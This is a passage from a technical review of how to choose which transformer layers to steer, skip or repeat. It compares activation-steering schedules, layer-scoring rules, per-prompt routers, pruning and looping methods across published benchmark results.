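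The same formula shows that equal budgets can also produce combined pushes of different sizes. To take invented cosines as an example, splitting a total of 10 evenly over nine neighbouring layers with a cosine of 0.8 gives a combined push of about 9, while splitting it evenly over 32 layers with an average cosine of 0.2 gives less than 5. An even band may simply push about twice as hard as a uniform schedule.

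Steering more layers can sometimes help, though. When Nelwan and Wicaksono chose the layers separately for each question, again with access to the correct answer, steering a third middle layer in Llama added 8 points on questions where there was room to improve.

### One trained vector or a vector at every layer

All the vectors so far came from contrasting prompts, so a poor result could mean a poor vector rather than a poor layer. Training the vectors reduces this problem. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and trained only vectors added to the residual stream, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. In one run they trained vectors at every layer together. In each of the others they trained a single vector at one layer, which roughly shows the most a constant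 vector can achieve there.

They measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the models sampling their answers at a temperature of 1:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| First layer only | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Last layer only | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

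Steering at the middle layers produced the largest gains in both models, but only modestly larger than at other layers. In Qwen, steering at any layer from 0 to 22 gave results between 35 and just over 40 per cent, which does not show a clear "mathematics range". The best layer was a little past the middle of the stack in Qwen and less than a third of the way up in Llama.

In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21 per cent, while the vector at layer 25 reached 38.2 per cent. Sinii and colleagues traced the gap to the normalisation at the input of layer 25, since a vector trained just after that step did almost as well as one at layer 25. Smooth schedules such as a Gaussian rely on neighbouring layers responding alike, so they don't account for a jump like this one.

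No single layer matched all layers together when the models sampled their answers. When they always chose the most likely token instead, Qwen reached 42.6 per cent with vectors at all layers and 43.9 with one vector at layer 15. Three other single layers also came out slightly ahead. This change alone raised the model without vectors from 14.3 to 24.8, so part of what training provides seems to be a stronger preference for tokens that the model already ranks highly. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single vector can act on the right mechanism but cannot concentrate the probabilities enough. (For Llama, their all-layer result without sampling repeats the sampled one digit for digit, so it may be a copying error.)

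Higher accuracy from steering a layer also doesn't mean that the layer does mathematics. No block comes after the last layer, so a vector there acts directly on the logits. In Qwen, its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

### Why the gains of different layers do not add up

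In Qwen, the vector at layer 14 raised accuracy by 25.7 points and the one at layer 16 by 25.8. If those gains were additive, the two vectors together would raise accuracy by 51.5 points, but vectors trained jointly at all 28 layers raised it by only 28.6. The 28 single-layer gains sum to about 603 points, well above the maximum possible gain of 100. A ceiling on accuracy explains part of the shortfall, since even full fine-tuning reached only 43.8 per cent. The comparison is also not a direct test of additivity, because the jointly trained vectors differ from the separately trained ones.

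Sinii and colleagues therefore measured how much each vector shifted the stream at every later layer, by subtracting the stream without the vector from the stream with it. They then compared each shift with the vector trained for that layer. The shift caused by layer 14's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with layer 15's vector, 0.23 with layer 17's and 0.11 with layer 20's, so by layer 20 it was nearly perpendicular to the trained vector.

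Perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues tested for this by training new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither new vector did as well as the original. The researchers conclude that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms, which is plausible, though two layers are a small sample.

The effects had become similar again by the final layer, where the average shifts had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75 for every starting layer except the last. Different vectors thus seem to produce much the same output through different intermediate changes. That would explain why steering at one layer can produce most of the effect of steering at all of them, and why a second vector adds so little to the first.

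It also means that no fixed rate converts strength at one layer into strength at another. With a cosine of 0.11, most of what reaches layer 20 from layer 14's vector points in a different direction from layer 20's own vector. If it instead arrived as 0.4 times layer 20's own vector, a strength of 1 at layer 14 would count as 0.4 at layer 20, and one could add the two strengths. A total such as the budget in the honesty experiment adds strengths whose effects have different directions and pass through different numbers of later blocks, so two schedules with the same total may not intervene equally strongly.

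*LinEAS* trains the interventions at all layers together on a single objective, because tuning each layer separately does not account for its effects on later layers. Joint training makes it harder to tell how much any one layer contributed to the result, which is why Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors separately. The best set of vectors for all layers therefore cannot show how much a range such as blocks 10 to 18 would achieve alone.

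## Choosing the layers by rule or for each prompt

A researcher who wants to steer any five of the 36 blocks in Qwen2.5-3B can choose them in

36! / (5! · 31!) = 376,992

ways. With only 100 test prompts, trying every set would still take almost 38 million runs. To avoid this, some researchers score each layer from the activations they have already recorded to build the steering vector. Others train a small additional model that chooses layers, or sets their strengths, for each prompt.

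A good set of layers may be easier to find than the number of possible sets suggests. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried every set of three layers, 4,960 in a 32-layer model, on each of their yes-or-no questions about traits. They compared the best set with the three layers that had the largest effects when steered alone on the same question. Averaged over each trait, those three layers were never more than about 2.6 percentage points behind. On questions with room to improve, the best set often included a layer at the very bottom of the model that had almost no effect. This happened in a third of cases in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 61 per cent in Aya-Expanse-8B, so the search was often, in effect, choosing two layers. But both methods require the correct answer, so neither can choose layers for a new question.

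### Scoring layers before steering

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, give each layer a score with two terms:

Sₗ = Dₗ + Cₗ

The first term, discriminability, measures how well the steering direction separates examples with and without the property. Once all the activations are projected onto that direction, D is the share of their variation that lies between the two groups. If the groups have means of 1 and −1 and each has a variance of 1, D is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The second term, consistency, compares the steering vector with the displacement in each pair of examples from the activation without the property to the one with it. C is the average cosine between the vector and these displacements. One then steers the highest-scoring layers, using the same ones for every prompt.

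Nelwan and Wicaksono reran this rule on their six traits. In Llama, the average probability of the target answer was 77.6 per cent without steering, 86.4 per cent with LayerNavigator's top three layers, and 85.3 per cent with the best single layer for each trait. The single layers were chosen using the test answers, which slightly inflates their result, but the top three layers still did only about 1 point better. In Aya, the average was about 87 per cent both without steering and with the top three layers, and 88.7 per cent with the best single layer.

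In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) propose almost the opposite criterion, under which a layer scores highly if its displacements differ a lot from one another. They standardise each coordinate of the activations, then treat the displacements as points. The score is the total length of the shortest network of straight lines between points that connects them all. For example, displacements of (1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 1) give a score of 2 + 1 = 3. Moving all three by the same amount does not change the score. The score therefore ignores the average displacement, which is the steering vector, except through the standardisation. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more variation between examples can raise this score while lowering discriminability, so the two criteria can rank layers in opposite orders.

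They tested five models on the same six traits and included randomly chosen layers for comparison. With three layers steered at once, the average probabilities were:

| Model | No steering | Random layers | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 79.7 |
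| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 82.9 | 81.8 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

In Llama 8B and the two larger Qwen models, every rule scored within 1.2 points of random choice. Much of the improvement in Llama 8B therefore seems to come from steering any three layers. Layer choice mattered far more in Qwen2.5-3B, where steering random layers hurt performance and the last variant gained more than 15 points.

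That variant scales every displacement to the same length before measuring the network. Over one, two and three layers, it beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and lost four, while the original version won seven and lost seven. This casts some doubt on the theory, because Nguyen and colleagues argue that the size of the displacements contains information LayerNavigator does not capture, yet the more successful variant discards size. A high score in that variant mostly means the displacements point in different directions, which would lower a layer's score in LayerNavigator.

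The two papers' LayerNavigator averages for Llama 8B agree to within 0.1 point, so the results for that model can also be compared with the best single layer. TopoSteer's top layer gave 83.4 per cent, about 2 points less than the best layer in a sweep. Its top three layers gave 85.9 per cent, slightly more than the best single layer.

Scores from an unsteered model might be wrong once the first vector is added. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tried adding vectors one at a time, recomputing all the scores and vectors after each. For the original version of TopoSteer, this lowered the average in 8 of 10 comparisons, so outdated scores were probably not the main problem.

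*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) selects layers by a threshold, so the number of steered layers can vary. The method uses each layer's steering vector to classify the examples the vector came from, and steers the layer only if the classifier's F1 score exceeds 0.7. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. For each chosen layer and token, the method then uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within roughly the range that contains 95 per cent of the activations from prompts that already show the behaviour. If no strength achieves this, it uses the one that comes closest.

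The experiments covered six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and seven datasets. On a performance score where higher is better, the method averaged 0.38 and the stronger of two constant settings averaged 0.20. The method failed badly in some cases, scoring −0.49 on MMLU in Qwen2.5-7B, where constant steering scored 0.04. The main comparison changes the layers and the strengths together, so it can't show what the threshold contributes. It also has no separate result for the best single layer.

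A classification threshold can also include layers where a property can be read but steering no longer works, such as the late layers of OLMo-3-32B in the "pro-human values" experiment. *Selective Steering* (2026) instead selects only layers where the two groups' average projections have opposite signs. A layer with averages of −1 and 1 meets this condition, but one with averages of 2 and 5 does not, even though those averages are further apart.

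Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that d′, another measure of how well the groups separate, reliably identifies the best layer. Nguyen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because choosing layers by discriminability alone did worse than random choice in 10 of 15 comparisons. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* reports only that layers with a high score on its own geometric measure are more likely to steer well. Such a score can still save time by suggesting where to begin a sweep.

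### Predicting the best layers from the prompt

All these rules choose one set of layers for a behaviour. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (*Where to Steer*, 2026) measured what a fixed layer loses when the best layer varies from prompt to prompt. They used 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions about personas and risky behaviours. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the difference in log-probability between the wanted and unwanted answers. The slope of that difference against strength is the question's steerability.

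Using each question's own best layer raised steerability by 55 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86 per cent in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared with the best fixed layer. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. The percentage gains are upper limits on what better layer selection could achieve, because picking the best of 32 or 40 results after seeing them also picks up quirks of individual questions.

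Some of the variation is real, though. In a control experiment, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered each question at the layers that worked best for another question with the same correct answer. The question's own best layers did better for every trait in both models.

To use this variation without knowing the answer, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt. They report that it consistently beat fixed layers, including on prompts unlike those in training. Nelwan and Wicaksono extended the idea to several layers, with three components:

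1. A ranker orders the layers. It reads 25 numbers that summarise an embedding of the prompt from a separate model, and training teaches it to reproduce each layer's measured effect on the training questions.
2. A direction classifier uses the same 25 numbers to predict whether the wanted answer is "yes" or "no".
3. A stopping gate adds layers in the ranker's order, runs the model briefly after each addition and checks the probability of the predicted answer. It stops when further layers no longer help or when "yes" and "no" become unlikely as answers, and it keeps the best number of layers so far.

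The average probabilities for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without the stopping gate, show how much depends on knowing the answer:

| Choice of layers | Needs correct answers when choosing | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, fixed | No | 81 | 85 | 86 |
| Ranker, per prompt | No | 87 | 92 | 94 |
| Best on average, fixed | Yes | 85 | 86 | 82 |
| Best for each prompt | Yes | 87 | 93 | 95 |

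With one layer, the fixed choice scored only about 2 points below the best choice for each prompt. Gadgil and colleagues' percentages might suggest a much larger gap, but the measures differ. A log-probability can keep rising when the answer is already almost certain, while a probability has little room to rise, and for 42 per cent of the Llama questions the target answer already had a probability of at least 99 per cent.

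A fixed choice of layers loses much more when the experimenter steers several layers at full strength. The best two fixed layers were more than 6 points behind the best two for each prompt, and the best three were about 13 points behind. In Aya, the differences were small even with three layers: 89 per cent for the best fixed layers, 90 for the ranker and 91 for the best layers for each prompt. 80 per cent of the questions there had almost no room to improve.

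One reason for the losses is that the same vector can help on some questions and hurt on others. With five fixed layers, steering corrected 228 wrong answers across all test conditions but made 249 right ones wrong. In Llama, steering at fixed layers raised the target probability by about 10 to 19 points when the correct answer was "yes", but lowered it for some traits when the answer was "no". The vectors therefore seem to encode partly the trait and partly the word "yes".

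This makes the ranker's success harder to interpret. The direction classifier predicted the correct answer for 96.6 per cent of test questions, so a simple classifier could almost pass the test without any steering. The ranker uses the same 25 numbers and might do well partly by choosing layers that favour "yes" for one group of prompts and layers that favour "no" for the other. The control with matched answers makes it unlikely that this explains all the variation in best layers, but it did not test the ranker itself. A useful comparison would let the ranker choose between only two fixed sets of layers, one for each predicted answer.

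The stopping gate has a clearer benefit. Averaged over all conditions, it raised the ranker's gain slightly, from 8.6 points with three layers to 8.8, and cut the rise in perplexity from 3.2 to 2.0. It used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. So part of a per-prompt method's gain can come from choosing how many layers to steer.

On 206 test questions where the model strongly opposed the target answer, no method of choosing layers could change 155 of the answers, even with access to the correct answer. The ranker also needs labelled data for every trait and model, because Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a separate one for each combination and did not test whether it transfers.

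### Combining a fixed layer with a prompt-specific one

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, combine the two approaches without training a predictor. For each of the Big Five traits, they add a very small steering vector at every layer on neutral prompts. They score the layers by how far the next-token probabilities move and how often the top token changes, then keep the best layer as the fixed choice. For each new prompt, they find the layer where steering changes the logits most, then steer both layers, giving the fixed one a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

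Neither test measures whether the change is towards the trait. A layer where any disturbance scrambles the output would also score highly, so it is important to check whether the answers are fluent.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a judge model's scores for high and low versions of a trait differed by an average of 2.64 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Fluency stayed high in many cases but fell from 4.7 to 3.4 when the researchers reduced conscientiousness, and from 4.3 to 3.4 when they increased neuroticism. The method also steered four other models of 4 to 24 billion parameters, though in Qwen2.5-14B an attempt to increase agreeableness lowered the score from 3.9 to 3.7.

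Bhandari and colleagues report that combining the layers separated high and low traits much more than either layer did alone. However, the combined method steers two layers, while the alternatives steer one. If adding a random layer at weight 0.2 had the same effect, choosing a layer for each prompt would contribute nothing.

### A controller with untrained layer weights

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, steer every layer and let a controller set the strengths. The controller reads activations from the last third of the layers at the end of the prompt. It outputs an overall strength s and a weight wₗ between 0 and 1 for each layer, and the intervention is

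hₗ → hₗ + 2 · s · wₗ · d

Here d is a fixed refusal direction, obtained by comparing the output embeddings of words such as "I cannot" and "Sure". Training pushes s towards 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones.

The objective contains s but none of the layer weights. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the weights are still trained indirectly, because they depend on a hidden layer that is also used to compute s. But the parameters that convert this hidden layer's output into weights receive no training signal, so they stay essentially at their random starting values. The weights can differ between prompts, but nothing in training makes them larger at the layers where steering works. Their average of 0.509 is close to the average expected from random values around the midpoint.

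Their apparent benefit is therefore surprising. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full controller refused 93.0 per cent of prompts from ToxicChat, a set of toxic user messages, compared with 71.8 per cent when every layer had a weight of 0.5. The difference may come from total strength. Halving the multiplier of 2 lowered the full controller's refusal rate to 68.7 per cent, so a somewhat larger multiplier might raise the rate for equal weights to 93 per cent. The random weights may also have worked well by chance. Retuning the multiplier for equal weights and repeating the test with several random sets would distinguish these explanations.

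Hegazy and colleagues also limited steering to separate ranges of layers. The refusal rate was 52.4 per cent with layers 0 to 10, 76.3 per cent with layers 11 to 21 and 81.2 per cent with layers 22 to 31. The last range had one layer fewer than the others, so its size does not explain its higher rate. The rate may be higher because d comes from the output embeddings and so suits layers close to the output.

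The controller is also larger than it sounds, with about 42 million parameters in its first layer alone for Llama-3.1-8B. It mostly learns to recognise harmful prompts, which can explain why general ability changed little, with MMLU falling from 63.0 to 60.8 per cent. When s is near zero, the model runs almost unchanged whatever the layer weights are.

### Gates trained at every layer

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, do train the strength at each layer. They keep the steering directions fixed and compute each strength aₗ from the current stream:

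aₗ = ⟨wₗ, hₗ⟩ + bₗ

In this formula wₗ is a learned vector and bₗ a learned number. Training makes example answers with the desired property more likely. It also penalises strengths that differ from the best constant strength, because otherwise the gates tend to shrink towards zero.

They tested nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on nine languages and 14 directions of behaviour, such as formal, funny or truthful. For a single property, the gates scored 1.3 to 21.9 points higher than using one constant strength at every layer. The gates also beat a plain instruction in the prompt in seven of the nine models.

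The gates helped more when the researchers combined a language with a behaviour:

| Method | Average score for both properties |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The difference between the two kinds of gates is good evidence that interventions interact. Both kinds use the same formula and number of parameters, but gates trained together learn from a stream that already contains the other property's vectors. They also get extra training on examples with both properties, which may account for some of the improvement.

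The gates also did less damage to general knowledge than constant strengths did. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 70.7 per cent without steering, 63.9 per cent when two properties were steered with joint gates, and 41.6 per cent with two constant strengths. The loss of almost 7 points with the gates is still substantial for anyone who wants to change only language and tone.

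It is unclear how much of this gain comes from adapting to the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gates for one property have about 131,000 trained numbers, while the constant method tunes only one. A constant strength is also a weak baseline because the stream grows so much with depth. Setting every wₗ to zero and training only the bₗ would give each layer one learned strength for all prompts, much like a Gaussian schedule but not restricted to a Gaussian shape. None of the five baselines does this. Such a schedule would need only 32 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and might achieve much of the gain without adapting to the prompt.

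## Skipping and repeating ranges of layers

Skipping or repeating blocks requires no steering vector or trained gate. The experimenter only decides which blocks run and how often, so there are few settings to try. A single graphics card can test repeating each of the 666 ranges in a 36-block model in one night. The experimenter can therefore easily find a range whose repetition raises a test score, but showing that the gain is real is much harder.

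### Why a second pass is not a gain of two

Skipping a block is a gain of 0, but repeating a range is not a gain of 2, because the second pass works on a stream that the first has already changed. Let F(h) be everything the range adds to the stream h. Suppose the stream is a single number and the range always brings it to 10, so F(h) = 10 − h. Starting from 4, one pass gives 10, doubling F(h) gives 16, and a second pass changes nothing. If the range instead adds half its input, one pass gives 6, doubling gives 8 and repeating gives 9. (Setting every block in the range to gain 2 is different again, because its later blocks then read the doubled writes of its earlier ones.)

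Repeating layers can also produce a stream unlike any that the later blocks received in training. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, compared 419 pairs of altered paths through a 7-billion-parameter model. The paths in each pair repeated the same number of layers on the same maths problem, but only one gave the right answer. In 69 per cent of pairs, the wrong path's final stream pointed further from the directions usual in the unaltered model. The stream's length barely distinguished right from wrong paths, which makes sense in a model that normalises the stream before using it. When they looped fixed ranges, one extra pass preserved accuracy, but further passes destroyed it.

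### Removing layers and repairing the model

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, a study first posted in 2024, deleted ranges permanently. To choose n layers, they compared the stream entering layer l with the stream n layers later, at the last token of a text:

d = (1/π) · arccos(⟨hₗ, hₗ₊ₙ⟩ / (‖hₗ‖ · ‖hₗ₊ₙ‖))

This is the angle between the two vectors divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees gives 0.1. They averaged it over many texts, deleted the range of layers with the smallest average, and connected the layers on either side. Then they "healed" the model by training a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

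In seven models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing about 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama 2, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models. Healing raised accuracy modestly and delayed the drop a little.

Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, accuracy soon fell towards chance, but after healing this method did about as well as the angle rule. A healed model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence about which layers the original needed. Only the results before healing apply to skipping layers at run time.

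MMLU scores also didn't reflect some of the damage. Next-token prediction worsened steadily with every layer removed, even after healing. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Accuracy on MMLU with written reasoning stayed flat at first, so Gromov and colleagues suggested that deep layers matter for harder reasoning and not for long answers as such. That test was weak because written reasoning lowered the intact model's MMLU score from about 69 to 43 per cent, so the model had little to lose when pruning damaged its reasoning.

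*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports a more serious problem than earlier work had found: removing very few layers can wipe out the benefit of letting a model reason for longer, while scores on knowledge tests stay stable. Light fine-tuning recovered little of the loss. The pruned models repeated themselves in loops, produced less varied reasoning and reconsidered their steps less often.

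### Running middle layers twice

Repeating layers attracted attention in 2024, when the independent researcher David Noel Ng duplicated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without any training, and the resulting model took first place on a public ranking of open models. In a follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) tested every range of layers in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and is much larger than a small model. He used 16 hard arithmetic questions and 16 dialogues from EQ-Bench, where the model rates the strength of four emotions in a character from 0 to 10.

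The best range, layers 24 to 34, raised the arithmetic score by 0.120 and the emotion score by 0.090, on scales from 0 to 1. Ng also tried 3,024 combinations of ranges and trained a model to pick promising candidates from two million more.

He then retested 397 leading settings on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 dialogues. Four settings offered the best trade-off between score and extra computation:

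| Layers run twice | Arithmetic | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31–33 | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30–34 | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26–33 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The winner of the first search is not among these four settings. It needs more computation than any of them, so it would be on the list if its combined gain had exceeded 0.129, the highest of the four. Its combined gain therefore fell from 0.210 to at most 0.129, though a different mix of questions may explain part of the drop. The emotion gain held up much better than the arithmetic gain, but all four settings include layer 33, so they are not independent confirmations. They were also the best of 397 on the new questions, which inflates their scores again, though less than before.

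Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%*, a blog post, applies Ng's method to Qwen3-4B. The 667 settings were the 666 ranges of its 36 blocks plus the unaltered model. The blogger used Ng's two original sets of 16 questions, allowed no written working and gave partial credit for correct digits. The combined score is the sum of the two averages:

| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Combined score |
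|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.054 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.090 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.154 |
| 21 | 1 | 1.179 |
| 21–22 | 2 | 1.192 |
| 14–35 | 22 | 1.202 |

The "+12%" in the title is the gain from repeating layer 21 once. Each fully correct answer adds 1/16 to the combined score, so this gain of 0.125 equals two more correct answers out of 32.

From a map of all the results, the blogger concluded that emotion gains are strongest around layers 7 to 15 and mathematics gains around layers 21 to 27, where emotion scores hardly change. If so, choosing a layer range would allow nearly separate control of the two abilities, which is what makes layer ranges attractive. But Ng's larger model does not show the same order. Its best range for emotions, layers 29 to 33, lies entirely inside its best range for arithmetic. When Ng repeated single layers, layer 10 was best for arithmetic and layer 27 for emotions, the reverse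 of the order in Qwen3-4B.

The zones within Qwen3-4B are also uneven. Repeating layer 2 or layer 5 helped, but repeating layer 3 ruined the output. The blogger found that repeating layers from 30 up produced garbage, yet the highest score came from a range that includes all of them. They report no retest on new questions and advise using larger benchmarks before relying on the result. Five runs on the same input gave identical output, which rules out randomness in the answers but doesn't show that the gain extends to other questions.

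### The best of 666 ranges

If all 666 ranges were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would still be about 3.1 standard errors above the average. On 100 right-or-wrong questions at 50 per cent accuracy, one standard error is 5 points, so the top range would look about 15 points better than it is. With 16 questions, the standard error is 12.5 points, and the top range would look almost 39 points better.

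Overlapping ranges make similar errors, so 666 results contain less independent luck than this assumes. But the advantage shrinks slowly as the number of independent settings falls:

| Independent settings | Best score above average | On 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 666 | 3.1 standard errors | 15 to 16 points |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors | 11 points |
| 20 | 1.9 standard errors | 9 points |

All settings also answer the same questions, so an easy set raises every score alike, and chance affects the difference between scores only through the answers that change. If a repeat switches 10 out of 100 answers between right and wrong, at random in either direction, the standard error of the difference is √10, or 3.2 points. The best of 50 such settings would gain about 7 points by chance.

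The largest gain in the Qwen3-4B sweep was 0.148. If repeating layers randomly moved the score on each question up or down by about 0.19, the best of 50 independent settings would reach that gain by chance. Of the 35 single-layer repeats that the blogger counts, 14 beat the unaltered model, fewer than the half expected from random changes with no average effect.

Seven of the eight best single layers lie between layers 17 and 26, which suggests a real effect. Independent luck would rarely produce such a cluster, although interventions on neighbouring layers might have produced the same few correct answers by chance. Retesting layer 21 alone on 400 new questions would give much better evidence, because it would avoid the bias from picking the best of many results. If 10 per cent of the answers changed, the standard error would be only 1.6 points.

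### Weaker repeats

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, kept the choice of range separate from most of the testing. They ran every range of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times on Winogrande, and every range scored below the unaltered model's 68.75 per cent. This seems to contradict the blog sweep, but the sweep used only two passes, which is a weaker intervention, and a different task.

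They then weakened the intervention by averaging the stream after each pass with the versions from earlier passes. The best range was now layers 10 to 13, at 69.53 per cent. With this range fixed, the model gained 0.2 to 1.0 points on four other benchmarks and lost 0.3 on a fifth, but each change was smaller than one standard error of the score. Random noise of the same size did worse than the loop on all five, so the extra passes may help a little. Llama 3 8B showed no consistent gain.

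Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, replace one full step through a range with smaller ones. With two half steps, the calculation is

h′ = h + ½F(h)

h″ = h′ + ½F(h′)

In Qwen3-1.7B, looping four middle layers this way raised the average score over 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Looping six layers lowered it by 0.82 points, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a variant that mixes in the ordinary output raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 2.64 points.

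Chen and colleagues argue that a block approximates a continuous path with one large step, and that smaller steps follow the path more accurately. However, training fitted the later blocks to the result of the large step, including its error. In the paper's toy network, following the path more accurately with half steps raised the error from 0.015 to 0.36, though plain repetition raised it further, to 2.88.

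Training can adapt the later blocks to a loop. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) trained Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters with and without a loop. They compared each looped model with the same model trained identically without the loop, and with the best unlooped use of the same computing time. Only the looped 0.8-billion-parameter model beat both. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the loop did not improve on identical training without it.

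### Repeating layers at uncertain tokens

Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion*, repeat layers only where the model is unsure of the next token. They measure this with the entropy of its probabilities p,

H = −Σ p · ln p

which is 0 if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The threshold selects roughly the 5 per cent most uncertain tokens. At these tokens, the top L layers run up to three more times. Their input is 80 per cent their original input and 20 per cent the model's final stream, rescaled to the same length. Raising the second share to 50 per cent lowered accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B from 65.0 to 56.6 per cent, and raising it to 90 per cent left only 0.6.

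The researchers tried every L from 1 to 10. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the scores were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 64.6 | 44.8 |
| Best single L | 65.0 | 47.4 |
| Majority vote over ten L | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| Oracle over ten L | 81.2 | 72.8 |

The oracle counts a problem as solved if at least one of the ten runs gets it right. Picking that run requires knowing the correct answer, so 81.2 per cent is the score a perfect selector would get, and a user could not reach it. An oracle score also rises with the number of attempts. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94 per cent of the time, though lucky guesses are much rarer on MATH-500, which is not multiple choice.

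A majority vote needs no answer key, but much of its gain probably comes from making ten attempts. In Qwen2.5-3B, a vote over ten randomly sampled runs with no repeated layers reached 72.6 per cent, higher than the vote over ten values of L. The best single L gained only 0.4 points, even though the researchers used the test answers to pick it. In this model, repeating layers seems to help more by producing different attempts to choose from than by improving any one attempt.

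### Routers that skip or repeat blocks

CoLa, the path search from the 2025 version of *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, skips or repeats one to four neighbouring layers at each step, runs the model and checks the result. It spends more trials on changes that have worked. Because the search needs each question's correct answer, its success rate is also an oracle score.

Heakl and colleagues used this kind of search only to produce training data for the routers in Dr.LLM. About 30 per cent of the 4,000 saved paths improved on the model's original answer, and the rest kept the original accuracy with fewer layers. The routers learned to reproduce these choices and matched them for 96.8 per cent of layers, though a router that always ran every layer once would have matched about 90 per cent.

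Across six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 2.25 points on test questions from the two training sources (science questions and mathematics) and fell by 0.85 points on eight other benchmarks. The routers also ran an average of five fewer layers per example, out of a total that can reach several hundred over the whole answer.

Štefánik and colleagues reran three routers on seven models of 7 to 31 billion parameters, using 980 MMLU questions that required the models to write out their answers. The unaltered models averaged 66.0 per cent and Dr.LLM averaged 62.3. PoLar, the router from the 2026 version of *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, also averaged 66.0, because it had learned not to change the path through the layers. MindSkip, which skips only attention parts, averaged 44.5. Some of the reruns used smaller budgets than the original work, which may have put the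 routers at a disadvantage.

Their own method uses ten solved examples to choose one path per subject. It accepts the altered path's answer only if the model is sufficiently more confident in it than in the ordinary answer. The method raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average, and about two thirds of that gain came from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

The same model improved much more on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. With a path chosen from each puzzle's two or three examples, accuracy on 177 new puzzles rose from 27.1 to 42.9 per cent. This is good evidence that repeating layers can help on questions other than those used to choose the repeat, at least in a model that starts with low accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, which started at 73.3 per cent, the same procedure lowered accuracy to 69.9 per cent. Searches with access to the answer were far less reliable, as two thirds of the paths that had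 seemed to solve an ARC-AGI puzzle failed when the researchers reordered the answer options.

### Accuracy is not tone or honesty

Nearly all these experiments measure whether an answer is correct. Even EQ-Bench scores how well a model predicts emotions in a dialogue. A model could get better at rating a character's anger without becoming kinder in its own replies.

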